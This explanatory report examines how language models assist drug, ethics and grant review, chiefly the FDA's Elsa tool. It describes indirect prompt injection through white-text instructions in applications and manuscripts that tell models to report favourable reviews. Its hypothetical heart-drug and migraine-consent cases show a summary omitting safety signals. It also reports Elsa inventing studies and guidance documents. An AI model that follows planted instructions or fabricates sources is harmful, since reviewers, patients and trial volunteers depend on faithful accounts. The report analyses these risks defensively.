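# Manipulation risks when language models assist drug, ethics and grant review

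## How drug, ethics and grant reviews work and why they turned to language models

Drug regulators decide whether a company may sell a medicine, research ethics committees decide whether an investigator may begin a study on people, and research funders decide whether a scientist gets public money. They base these decisions mostly on documents that applicants submit. Some of these bodies now use large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text to read and write language, to summarise, check or sort the applications. The applicants write the text that the model reads, and they benefit if its output is favourable.

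In a hypothetical case, a company applies to sell a heart drug. A table deep in one of its study reports lists nine patients whose liver test results rose during treatment. The same report contains an instruction, in white type on a white page, for any language model to describe the drug's safety as unremarkable. A reviewer at the regulator asks a model for a two-page summary of the safety findings. The summary is fluent and mostly right, but it omits the nine patients. The reviewer, who has other files waiting, finds nothing in it to follow up. Because the table was in the file, the company can say that it disclosed everything.

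People have already hidden instructions in white type in scientific papers. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts on a public preprint server in July 2025 with concealed instructions to AI reviewers. More than half of them just ordered a positive review. The damage this trick could do to a drug, ethics or grant decision depends on what else the reviewer looks at, which differs a good deal between the three.

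### Drug review

In the United States, a drug company, also called the sponsor, sends a New Drug Application (NDA) to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, in the government's online code of regulations, requires the company to write a summary about as detailed as a medical journal article, ending with a discussion of benefits and risks. The application must also include technical sections and, with limited exceptions, tables of data on each patient in each study. The company must also send the individual case forms of patients who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event. The FDA may pass the summary on to its outside advisers, so they may read the company's own account of the drug even when no language model is involved.

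At the FDA, a team of specialists divides the work of reviewing a drug application. According to *Step 4*, the agency's guide for patients, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline reviews their work. Once the team accepts the application as complete, the team has six to ten months to review it. A project manager collects the separate reviews into one package, the team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides.

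The legal test for whether a drug works is "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the statute ties to adequate and well-controlled investigations. Two such trials used to be the default, but in June 2026 the FDA proposed making one persuasive trial plus "confirmatory evidence" the normal route, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). That evidence could come from other drugs in the same class, from records of how the disease runs untreated, or from knowledge of how the drug acts. Under the draft, it should be strong enough to stand in for a second trial. Unlike the result of a second trial, though, it needs an argument, written by the applicant, for why it bears on the drug under review. If the draft becomes final, more of the case for some drugs will probably rest on the kind of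 prose that reviewers may ask a language model to summarise.

Besides judging effectiveness, the team has to decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. A wrong approval exposes patients to a drug that harms them or does nothing, and a wrong refusal keeps a working treatment from people who need it. The gene therapy Elevidys, for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how hard this is. PharmaVoice recounts that Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biologics centre, approved it twice against the advice of reviewers who had flagged insufficient and conflicting data. Marks cited the need for flexibility with rare diseases. A teenage patient later died after taking the drug. The dispute was between officials over evidence and did not involve software. Officials would not get to debate a doubt that a faulty summary had left out.

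### Ethics review

An investigator who wants to run a study on people sends an ethics committee the study plan, called the protocol, and the information that participants will receive before they consent. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires it to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. The FDA's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), requires a majority of members to be present when the board meets, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. A majority of those present must approve a study, and the board can also refuse it or demand changes. Some minimal-risk studies go through a faster procedure, which eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* lists separately.

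The committee asks whether the investigator has minimised the risks to participants and whether participants will know enough to consent, according to *Actions Needed to Improve Federal Oversight and Examine Effectiveness*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress. It also weighs the remaining risks against the expected benefits. If it wrongly approves a study, volunteers face avoidable risks or agree to something they did not understand, while a wrong refusal stops useful research without patients who might have benefited ever knowing.

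### Grant review

To apply for a grant, scientists send a research proposal to a funder, usually through their universities. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, three assigned reviewers each write a critique, and then a committee of scientists votes. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields, a staff scientist called a program officer gathers reviews and recommends whether to fund the proposal.

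Grant review has no fixed threshold of proof. Reviewers estimate what each project might achieve and compare it with competing proposals. Under NIH's present procedure, set out in *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), committees discuss roughly the top third of applications. They label the middle third "competitive but not discussed", which leaves it eligible for funding, and the lowest third "not competitive". A small undeserved boost can therefore move a proposal into a higher group, and because the budget is limited, another proposal loses out. Errors are also hard to detect afterwards. Patients' outcomes may reveal that a drug should not be on sale, but nobody can observe what a rejected project would have found.

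### What a reviewer can check without the applicant

US drug reviewers are in the strongest position to check an applicant's claims. Their statisticians run their own analyses of the safety and efficacy data, according to FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*. According to an older FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a medical reviewer may, for example, analyse the drug's effect in a group of patients that the sponsor did not analyse separately, or disagree about which patients should count and redo the effectiveness analysis. In the case of the heart drug, a statistician who tabulated the liver tests directly would find the nine patients even if the summary left them out. The patient data also come from the applicant, so FDA inspectors visit clinical sites to look for signs that someone fabricated, manipulated or withheld data.

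Few regulators examine "raw" clinical data, and the FDA often presents itself as the only one in the world that does, according to Endpoints News' *Following in FDA's footsteps, EMA plots transition to reviewing raw clinical data*. Companies applying to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) send clinical summaries or list individual patients in PDF files, a format that EMA says can hinder analysis. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* describes a pilot, running since July 2022, in which selected companies voluntarily submit structured patient-level data instead. Psarelli (2025), presenting for the agency in *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot*, gave a timetable with a follow-up report due at the end of 2026 and new EU pharmaceutical law expected in 2028 or later. Outside the pilot, European assessors have less data than American ones for checking whether a summary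 is misleading.

An ethics committee reviews a study before it begins, so it has no results to reanalyse. Its members can consult the literature, question the investigator and insist on changes, but they depend largely on the investigator for the facts of the planned study. GAO tested this reliance in a 2009 undercover investigation, reported in its *Human Subjects Research*. Its staff sent committees a fictitious protocol and dealt with them entirely by e-mail and fax. They also set up a bogus committee, which could have approved the fake study. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that the department did not verify the facts in applications for assurances, which are institutions' formal promises to follow the federal rules on human research. Practice may have tightened since then.

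Regulators rarely inspect ethics committees' work after a review. From 2010 to 2021 the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, enough to reach 13% of the committees that review drug and device research, according to GAO figures in PharmTech (2023). The health department's office for human research made three or four routine inspections a year.

Grant reviewers know their field, can read the applicant's earlier papers and can tell whether a method is plausible. But the preliminary results and the promises come from the applicant, and in ordinary grant review the panel votes without seeing the raw data or having anyone inspect the laboratory.

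So a model that misreads a file should do the most harm in ethics and grant review, where reviewers have little to go on besides the text. But errors can also be hard to catch in drug review because the applications are so long. One person can read a whole protocol or grant proposal and notice that a summary is wrong, while nobody on a drug review team reads the whole application closely. The application contains the data that would expose the error, but reviewers need a reason to open them, and they have none when the summary reads smoothly.

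### How a model reads a file

The process has three steps. Software first extracts the text. A PDF stores each character together with its position, size and colour, and a typical extraction program copies the characters and drops the rest. White type on a white page comes out exactly like black type. (Some systems give the model images of the pages instead, or both.)

The software then builds a prompt, the full text given to the model, by joining the extracted document to an instruction from the reviewer or the tool's developer, such as to summarise the safety findings. If the document is too long, the software feeds it in pieces or first selects passages that seem relevant, in which case the passages it leaves out cannot influence the answer.

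In the last step, the model processes all of this as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and generates a reply one token at a time. Everything earlier in the sequence can affect each new token.

Language models are vulnerable to manipulation because they receive the reviewer's request and the applicant's document as text in the same stream, with no partition between them. A well-built database keeps commands and data apart, so if someone types "delete all records" into the surname box, the database stores those words as a surname. Developers of language models label the parts of the text and train models to give the user's request priority. This makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the document but does not rule it out. Lin writes that models are unable to tell document content from embedded instructions, which is a little too strong, since hidden prompts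 had no effect in Lin's own trial when the user expressly asked for criticism.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in a document so that a model reading it follows them instead of doing its user's task. It is "indirect" because the attacker controls only the file and types nothing into the reviewer's system.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or overlook what it missed, when checking for oneself would have revealed the error. In the heart drug case, the injection makes the model leave the nine patients out of the summary, and automation bias leads the reviewer to trust the summary without opening the table.

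### Workload and staffing

Reviewers have less and less time for such checking. In September 2026, NIH had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 council, one of three funding rounds a year, and the deadlines for small-business grants had not yet passed. The previous record, from May 2026, was 33,640. To cope, most NIH committees discuss only 30 to 35% of applications, down from about half. Every application still gets three written critiques, but for the majority that the committee never discusses, those critiques are most of the expert scrutiny they receive. If one of the three reviewers relied on a misled model, no colleague would have the chance to object in discussion.

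NSF made deeper cuts to its review process. Its staff memorandum *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (December 2025) followed a 43-day government shutdown and a large reduction in staff. It lowered the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two, one of which an NSF employee may write in rare cases. It pressed program officers to use triage, an early sorting that decides which proposals get a full panel discussion, and announced that panellists would lose the right to request discussion of proposals that triage had excluded. The memorandum also explicitly links the staff shortage to greater automation. It told program officers to make the most of "available automated merit review tools", especially those that identify proposals to return without review, but it does not specify whether any of these tools are language models.

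The FDA is short of both staff and experience. Its drug centre began the 2025 fiscal year with 6,044 employees and ended it with 4,951, a fall of 18%, according to the FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)*. By the end of December 2025 it had 4,888. The biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, shrank from 1,373 to 1,122 over the same 15 months. Hiring at the drug centre picked up in the following quarter but still fell short of departures, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*.

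Counts of the FDA's vacancies vary. PharmaVoice put them at about 2,200 around the middle of 2026, and Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, at more than 1,000 in November. New staff will not quickly replace the managers who took early retirement after decades of service, and long experience with such files helps a reviewer notice when a summary has left something out. GAO's *FDA* (2026) traces deficiencies in the agency's oversight to difficulties in recruiting, keeping and training staff that began before the cuts. The FDA introduced Elsa, its in-house language model assistant, during these losses, but the timing alone does not prove that the losses led the agency to introduce it.

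Independent ethics committees, which work outside the hospitals and universities that run the studies, reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, according to GAO findings relayed by UAMS, the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. Mergers have reduced the number of these committees, and a handful now do a large share of the work. Critics already worried that commercial committees review too hastily. If a large committee adopts a language model, it exposes many studies at once to any weakness in that model.

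## Language models inside drug regulators

The FDA opened Elsa to all its employees on 2 June 2025. In its announcement, the agency described Elsa as a tool for reading, writing and summarising that could condense reports of adverse events, compare drug labels and write code for databases. It said staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols and to choose targets for inspection. But some employees told the news outlet Stat that the agency had so far only piloted Elsa for summarising text, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025).

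At first, Elsa worked mainly on files that reviewers selected. By May 2026, the FDA had begun connecting Elsa to the systems where it stores applications. The agency had also added web search and agents, which are models set up to plan and carry out several steps with software tools.

### How Elsa worked at its launch

A reviewer uploaded a document and typed a question or request, and Elsa returned an answer, a summary, a draft or code. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, quotes a reviewer who uploaded test reports, asked questions about them and had Elsa compare them with ISO technical standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found two minor mistakes. Two senior officials got worse results when they asked questions without uploading a file. Elsa's answers named Robert Califf as head of the FDA, although Marty Makary held the post at the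 time. The model's training data ended in April 2024.

Chew and Yang (2026) report in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that the consultancy Deloitte built Elsa, which grew out of CDER-GPT, an earlier tool at the FDA's drug centre. They say Elsa uses retrieval-augmented generation. In a typical system of this kind, software splits documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. The model then uses those passages to write its answer.

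This kind of search can miss information even without manipulation. In the heart drug case, a request to summarise the safety findings might match the company's paragraphs about safety better than a table of liver tests, in which case the model would never receive the data on the nine patients.

Accounts differ on how many of the FDA's own documents Elsa could search in its first months. At launch, the agency promised staff access to internal documents. But a reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, from July 2025, said Elsa had no access to agency files and that the FDA had not integrated it across its centres. "FDA does not want to let the Anthropic engineers see our files," the reviewer explained. Elsa used an Anthropic model at the time. Chew and Yang, writing eight months later, describe a system connected to FDA document stores. The accounts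 are compatible if those stores held reference material but not companies' applications, or if the FDA connected the stores later.

### Reports of invented studies

On 23 July 2025 CNN published interviews with six current and former FDA employees. Three said that Elsa helped with work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said that it made up studies and misrepresented real research, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. When staff asked it basic questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class were approved for children, it gave confident wrong answers. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one employee told CNN. Futurism quotes another employee from the same report, who complained of losing a lot of time to the extra vigilance that Elsa required.

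The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies when the letters cited FDA guidance, because it made up guidance documents. One invented passage was so convincing that colleagues searched the FDA's network for the document.

That search exposed the invention, but a reviewer can't search for an omission they don't know about. CNN also raised this problem, giving the hypothetical example of Elsa summarizing a 20-page paper on a new drug in one paragraph, which might miss a warning sign. CNN's sources had seen inventions and distortions themselves.

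Officials gave inconsistent accounts of whether Elsa could hallucinate. In June 2025, before the CNN report, the FDA's AI chief, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff worked on documents, because the system forced it to give citations. Walsh later told Regulatory Focus (2025), in *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*, that this held for questions put to a document library with citations switched on, and that Elsa could otherwise hallucinate like any other model. After the CNN report, a spokesperson for the health department told NOTUS that anyone versed in language models knows "they inherently hallucinate". The FDA had therefore put in place guardrails, disclaimers and training.

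Makary told CNN that these specific concerns were new to him and that staff were free not to use Elsa, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). The health department accused CNN of relying on disgruntled former employees and on people who had never used the current version. Walsh conceded to CNN that Elsa could "potentially hallucinate" and suggested that more detailed questions would help. (Gizmodo attributes the concession to Makary, but both Futurism and The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* attribute it to Walsh.)

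Walsh is partly right about citations, since a reviewer who can click through to a source will quickly notice that a study does not exist. But a citation only identifies a sentence's supposed source. The sentence may still distort that source, and no citation points to a table that the answer left out. If the applicant planted the misleading text, the citation will lead to the applicant's own file and appear valid.

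Nobody in these exchanges gave a count of errors. A handful of anonymous employees described what they had seen, and the agency disputed their accounts without releasing figures. The FDA has since replaced the model, so the 2025 complaints are evidence about early versions of Elsa and cannot be used to estimate the current version's error rate.

### The agent tools of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, the FDA gave all staff tools for building agents (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*). A reviewer using the first version of Elsa got one reply to each request. With an agent, the reviewer sets a goal, such as preparing for a meeting with a company, and the system plans and carries out the steps, possibly using several models, then returns the finished product. The FDA listed meeting management, pre-market product reviews, "review validation", safety monitoring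 after approval, and inspections among the possible uses. It stressed that staff did not have to use the tools.

The FDA invited its staff to spend two months building agents and to demonstrate them at an internal event in January 2026. The announcement did not include a worked example of an agent reviewing an application. The law firm Mintz pointed out in *FDA in Flux* (2025) that the agency had prescribed no official uses and was leaving employees to develop and validate their own.

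Agents could make a faulty reading harder to notice, because each step works from the output of the previous one. Suppose an agent summarises a study report, compares the summary with the drug's proposed label, and then drafts questions for the company. If the summary omits the nine patients, the agent will find nothing wrong with the label and will draft no question about the liver. The reviewer will see a competent list of questions about other things. This is an inference from how agents work, and no such FDA case has come to light.

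The FDA did not define "review validation". If it means that an agent checks a finished review, the value of the check depends on what the agent reads. An agent that goes back to the patient data could catch an omission, but one that rereads the same misleading study report could repeat the first model's mistake and appear to confirm it.

### From Claude on Amazon's cloud to Gemini on Google's

Sources disagree about which company's model Elsa uses and where it runs, mostly because both changed in 2026. An FDA official told Al-Faruque that Elsa used Anthropic's Claude at launch, and a reviewer confirmed this to NOTUS. The FDA told Axios that it had built Elsa in GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services reserved for sensitive government data. In December 2025 the FDA still described its AI tools as running in "a high-security GovCloud environment".

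On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company and the Defense Department failed to agree on how the military could use them. The health department, which includes the FDA, cut off direct access to Claude the following Monday. The department still allowed OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool*. An FDA employee quoted in NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* could still reach Claude through Elsa just after the ban. According to a banner on an internal website, Gemini was already available in Elsa and would become its primary model.

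By 6 May 2026 the FDA was describing Elsa as built in Google's cloud. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) also places the original version there, which is probably a mistake given what the FDA told Axios in 2025. Elsa most likely ran on Claude in Amazon's cloud until early March 2026, then used both Claude and Gemini for a period, and was running on Gemini in Google's cloud by May.

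The employee who spoke to NOTUS said the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts for the old model, and doubted that Gemini could match Claude at analysing complex study reports. Chew and Yang argue that the FDA could not simply swap one model for the other, because Deloitte had tuned the document search and prompt templates to Claude's behaviour. The agency would have to rebuild and retest the whole chain. A model from another company may also differ in which planted instructions it follows, so the FDA could learn little about the new system's resistance to manipulation from any tests it ran on the old one.

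### Elsa 4.0 and the merged data

In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 together with HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a data platform that merges more than 40 systems holding applications and other submissions from all the agency's centres. Until then, reviewers had to upload documents into each chat. Once the two systems are connected, a reviewer can type a question and have Elsa search HALO for the answer. Elsa can reply with text, a chart, a statistical analysis or a draft document, and staff can build custom agents for repeated tasks.

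In the FDA announcement, Walsh said that staff used to carry data to Elsa, which now "sits on top of our data". This was premature, because the FDA had finished merging the data sources but, by its own account, had only begun to integrate HALO with Elsa. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* that Sridhar Mantha, then the acting chief information officer, said HALO keeps data "compartmentalized and segmented by center". A drug reviewer may therefore be unable to search everything in HALO.

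Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who may need the maker's earlier submissions, the clearances of similar devices, the main clinical studies and reports of malfunctions after sale. Traditionally the reviewer has to search several internal systems for these, but one HALO query could cover them all. Athni also warns that errors in finding or combining documents would no longer be confined to a single query and could spread through the rest of a review.

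Judging by the FDA's description, the new features probably also widen the range of outside text that can reach an answer. Reviewers who upload a file know which document the model is reading and who wrote it, but software that searches a merged store may pick passages from documents the reviewer has never opened, such as an old application, a different company's submission or a report of side effects. An instruction planted in one of these documents could remain there for years and then affect an answer about something else.

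Elsa 4.0 also converts scanned documents and images into searchable text. This helps with old files, which often consist of page images that a text search cannot read. It also allows words in a scanned letter or figure, which a text-only system would have missed, to enter the prompt.

Elsa's web search is harder to assess. In 2025 Walsh called an internet connection "a big security risk" and doubted that Elsa would ever have live access. The FDA now says that Elsa can draw on "refreshed secure web data" but "is not connected to the internet", so the agency may be searching a stored copy of selected web pages. A stored copy would address Walsh's concern that confidential information could leak out. It would do less to keep out misleading text, because copied pages keep their authors' wording. Text from a company's website or a sponsored article could then reach a reviewer through the same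 tool as the trial data. The FDA has not explained how it chooses the pages.

But access to more data could also expose a misleading application. In the heart drug case, a search across HALO might find evidence that contradicts the company's summary, such as the table of liver tests or an earlier trial with the same problem. A reviewer who could upload only the study report would not get that help. Which effect is stronger will depend largely on which passages the search ranks first, and the FDA has not published how the ranking works.

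Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* already advises companies to check how "AI-ready" their summaries and main tables are, use consistent terms and make sure each conclusion can be traced to the underlying data. These steps would also help a human reader, but the advice confirms that companies expect a model to read their applications and have begun to prepare for it.

The FDA also uses AI to decide how closely to inspect. A pilot that began in April 2026 sends inspectors for a single day to sites that an AI-backed analysis has rated low risk, including some in clinical research. According to Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months*, the criteria include product type, earlier inspection results and features of the site's operations. Inspectors had completed more than 40 of these visits by May, and in most they found nothing that called for action. An applicant's prose should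 influence these ratings less than it influences a summary, and an inspector who finds a problem can extend the visit. A wrong rating would still matter, because inspections are one of the FDA's few ways to check data without relying on the company.

### Usage, time savings and validation

Many FDA employees use the tools. In June 2025 Walsh put the average at about 6,000 users a week. By December, according to the FDA, more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily. Hogan Lovells reports that in April 2026 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to accelerate drug approvals. These figures do not form a trend, since the first counts weekly users, the second covers all staff and the third covers reviewers and any AI tool. They also don't distinguish between kinds of use, so a reviewer who asks Elsa to tidy up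 meeting notes counts the same as one who relies on it to summarise a safety report.

In the best-known claim about time savings, Makary announced at the launch that a reviewer had cut a task from two or three days to six minutes. He did not identify the task or make clear whether the six minutes included checking the result. *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (McKay, 2025) reports that Makary had also celebrated the agency's first AI-assisted review on an FDA podcast a few weeks before the launch. In May 2026, an official gave a more specific figure, saying that AI tools let the agency process public records requests 85% more efficiently than by hand. But redacting and sorting records is different work from judging whether a drug is safe, so this figure does not imply a saving in drug review.

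The FDA has released no comparable figure for accuracy, and its announcements of June 2025, December 2025 and May 2026 contain no error rate or description of a test. Mintz noted in December that none of the agency's announcements had mentioned validation parameters, and an industry source told Drug Discovery News that there was little information on how the FDA had validated Elsa. The health department told NOTUS that the pilot had markedly improved efficiency, but it provided no data. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on judging the credibility of AI models used in regulatory decisions, but according to BiopharmaTrend, the draft excluded operational tools such as Elsa.

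The FDA says its experts verify everything that goes into and comes out of Elsa. That is a duty of the staff, and the statement doesn't show how often they succeed. A useful test would count how many known safety problems in old applications appear in Elsa's summaries of them. Repeating the test with instructions planted in the applications would also measure Elsa's resistance to manipulation. The FDA may have run such tests internally, but outsiders cannot tell.

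### Changes of leadership in 2026

Makary resigned in May 2026, the month Elsa 4.0 appeared. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that Walsh and Mantha had also left by late July. The FDA had lost the commissioner who promoted Elsa, the AI chief who had publicly explained its safeguards and the official in charge of the data platform. Kyle Diamantas, who became acting commissioner, said AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led and governed the agency's AI work.

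The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The agency's leadership changed again when Diamantas resigned effective 4 December and the department named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Brenner is an adviser to Kennedy and a former FDA official, according to Scripps News' *RFK Jr. adviser Sara Brenner named acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

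The turnover has not ended the programme, but it may have done more harm to continuity. A web page that the FDA (2026) updated in November still describes tools for its employees, now under the name "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies have used for all AI since an executive order in September. Within three months the agency replaced Elsa's model, moved it to another cloud and started connecting it to HALO, and soon afterwards it lost the people who had overseen those changes. Their successors have to maintain safeguards they did not design, and outsiders have little documentation to check them against.

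### Tools at other regulators

European and British regulators have used AI for narrower jobs. EMA's Scientific Explorer helps staff at EMA and the national medicines agencies search scientific and regulatory information that the agencies already hold. In 2020, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) bought software from Genpact to process the many side-effect reports it expected from Covid-19 vaccination. The software, which predates today's chat assistants, was meant to pick out details from the free text of those reports.

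These tools differ from Elsa in whose text they process and how much of the reading they take over. To mislead the MHRA's software, someone would have to submit false reports of side effects, which can distort a safety database with or without AI. Someone who distorted a search in Scientific Explorer could hide a document from an assessor, but the assessor would still read the documents that came up. Elsa can summarise a company's pending application for an FDA reviewer, so a misleading passage in the application could influence the reviewer's judgement more directly.

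## Language models in research ethics review

The best-documented uses of language models in research ethics occur before applications are submitted. Universities offer investigators models for checking their drafts. There is less evidence of committees using models to judge applications, and much of the literature consists of proposals and small tests.

### Tasks in use and tasks proposed

Appalachian State University, in North Carolina, gave its investigators an AI proofreading tool in June 2025. More than 80% of applications to its review board need edits, according to the university's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool*. An investigator uploads a draft as a PDF, and an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud comments on its clarity, lists major inconsistencies and suggests whether the study might qualify for exemption. The university tells investigators that the tool does not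 replace official review.

Northeastern University offers ready-made prompts for Anthropic's Claude. One prompt in its *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* has the model check everything the investigator plans to submit against IRB regulations and the university's own policies. The University of Virginia's *Large Language Models for IRB Protocol Generation* describes a chatbot, still in development, that would help researchers write the protocol.

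These tools should mostly produce better applications, but they also let investigators test drafts privately before submitting them. If a tool flags a risk, the investigator can in principle either redesign the study or reword the description of the risk until the flag disappears, and the committee sees only the final version.

Commercial boards have started to use models too. According to *Technology Focus*, a publication by WCG, which runs one of these boards, the company has Microsoft Copilot available in Word to search documents and answer questions about them. It has also explored using Copilot in work on consent forms. In a promotional interview with Clinical Trials Arena, WCG's chief executive described an AI-based submission platform that includes a quality check before review. WCG also works with the MRCT Center, a clinical trials policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and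 Harvard, on a task force that in 2026 turned to the use of AI in running clinical research.

In the clearest hospital example, the board at Emplify Health-Gunderson now asks applicants whether they used AI to write the protocol, according to *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, a trade article from November 2025. As its title suggests, the article treats the boards' own use of AI as still to come.

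The more ambitious tasks are mainly proposals. Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025), in *Chat-IRB?*, suggest that a model could flag risks and legal problems, write a preliminary report that tentatively weighs risks and benefits, and compare the protocol with the consent form. It could also recommend a level of review, which in the United States means exemption, a faster "expedited" review or a meeting of the full board. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* describes a study in which AI tools gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review. However, explaining the criteria is easier than applying them to an application whose author wants a quick decision.

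An applicant probably has the most to gain from misleading the model when it sorts studies. If the model wrongly places a study in the exempt category and a busy staff member agrees, the members never meet to review it. When a preliminary report misses a risk, they still have the protocol in front of them at their meeting.

Models could also help draft the committee's letters. In the SPIRIT interview *Chat-IRB?*, Joel Seah, a co-author of the proposal, suggests that a model may help committees explain their decisions to investigators. This seems less risky than sorting, provided that the members decide first, because a letter drafted before then would also propose a decision.

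### Tests of accuracy

*Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, an early test, used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT that could process only about 2,000 words, so the researchers described imaginary studies in 100 words or fewer. A year later, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) discussed their test of several models on research cases in *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* According to Porsdam Mann and colleagues, each of four models found several ethical issues in all seven cases, but there were key omissions.

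Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, then tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on actual Japanese trial documents to see whether they could extract the facts a committee needs. Separate assistants covered the study's background, its design, the risks and benefits in the protocol, and those in the consent form. The researchers ran each assistant ten times, and one assessor compared the answers with the documents. On the background, GPT-4o was fully accurate in eight runs and GPT-4 in three, and the other runs were partly accurate. Both models were accurate every time on the design and on the risks and benefits.

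The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one, a model shortened "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", which turns a biosimilar (a close copy of a biological drug) into the original product. In another test, GPT-4o listed exactly two benefits to participants in every run when given the researchers' detailed instructions, but between three and eight, and 5.3 on average, when given an ordinary prompt. The additions included compensation for health risks and the protection of personal information, which are safeguards rather than reasons to join a trial. A committee using that list would weigh the risks against an inflated set of benefits, even though no applicant had tried to mislead anyone.

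Besides, the scores measure faithfulness to the document. A model that accurately repeated a misleading consent form would get full marks.

A 2025 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, tested language models on routine checks of six British clinical trial applications. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot answered 32 standard queries about the participant information sheets, such as whether a sheet defined its acronyms. The standard for the checks was guidance from the Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics committees in England, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude was the most accurate and found the most departures from the guidance.

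Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj came closer to testing ethical judgement. They compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two trained ethicists on a draft proposal to collect online data about children who promote beauty products. They used only this one proposal, so the study cannot provide an error rate.

None of these three studies judged model output against a committee's decisions. Before trusting a model to flag or sort applications, a committee would want to know how often it passes a study that members would have stopped or changed, and how often it raises a problem that they would dismiss. False alarms take up members' time, and if they are frequent, members may stop reading the flags. The percentages from the Japanese study don't measure either rate.

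Committee decisions would be an unreliable standard for judging a model. Fukataki and colleagues did not use published review results as a benchmark because nobody had validated them. Committees also interpret the rules very differently, so a model could agree closely with one and poorly with another on the same protocols. A better test might be to plant known defects in sound applications and count how many the model finds. Running the model on the unaltered applications would show how often it raises false alarms.

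All the models in these tests are now old, and Seah refers to GPT-4o as retired. Current models would probably extract facts more accurately, but greater accuracy would not help with the next case, where the model correctly reads the wrong document.

### An invented example: the consent form that plays down a risk

Suppose an investigator wants to test a new migraine drug. The protocol is 120 pages long. On page 74, the rules for stopping treatment mention that 3 of the 150 people who took the drug in an earlier trial developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and that one of them needed intensive care. The "Possible risks" section of the six-page consent form lists headache and nausea, and adds that some people had "temporary changes in heart tests" and that doctors will monitor everyone's heart closely.

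A committee member uploads both documents and asks for a summary of the risks to participants. The software selects the passages closest to the request, as Elsa's document search does. "Possible risks" in the consent form matches much better than a page about cardiac enzymes and dose interruption, so the model works mainly from the consent form. It writes that the main risks are headache, nausea and temporary changes in heart tests, which the investigators will monitor. This agrees with the consent form only because it came from the form, but the member checks one against the other and concludes that volunteers will know what they are agreeing to.

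For a direct comparison, the model first works from the protocol alone and lists every harm, with its frequency, severity and page number. In a separate session it makes the same list from the consent form. The member then sees the two lists next to each other:

| | Protocol | Consent form |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Myocarditis (page 74) | "Temporary changes in heart tests" |
| Frequency | 3 of 150 people | Not stated |
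| Severity | One person in intensive care | "Temporary" |
| Precaution | Blood test and heart tracing every two weeks; stop the drug if abnormal | Doctors will monitor closely |

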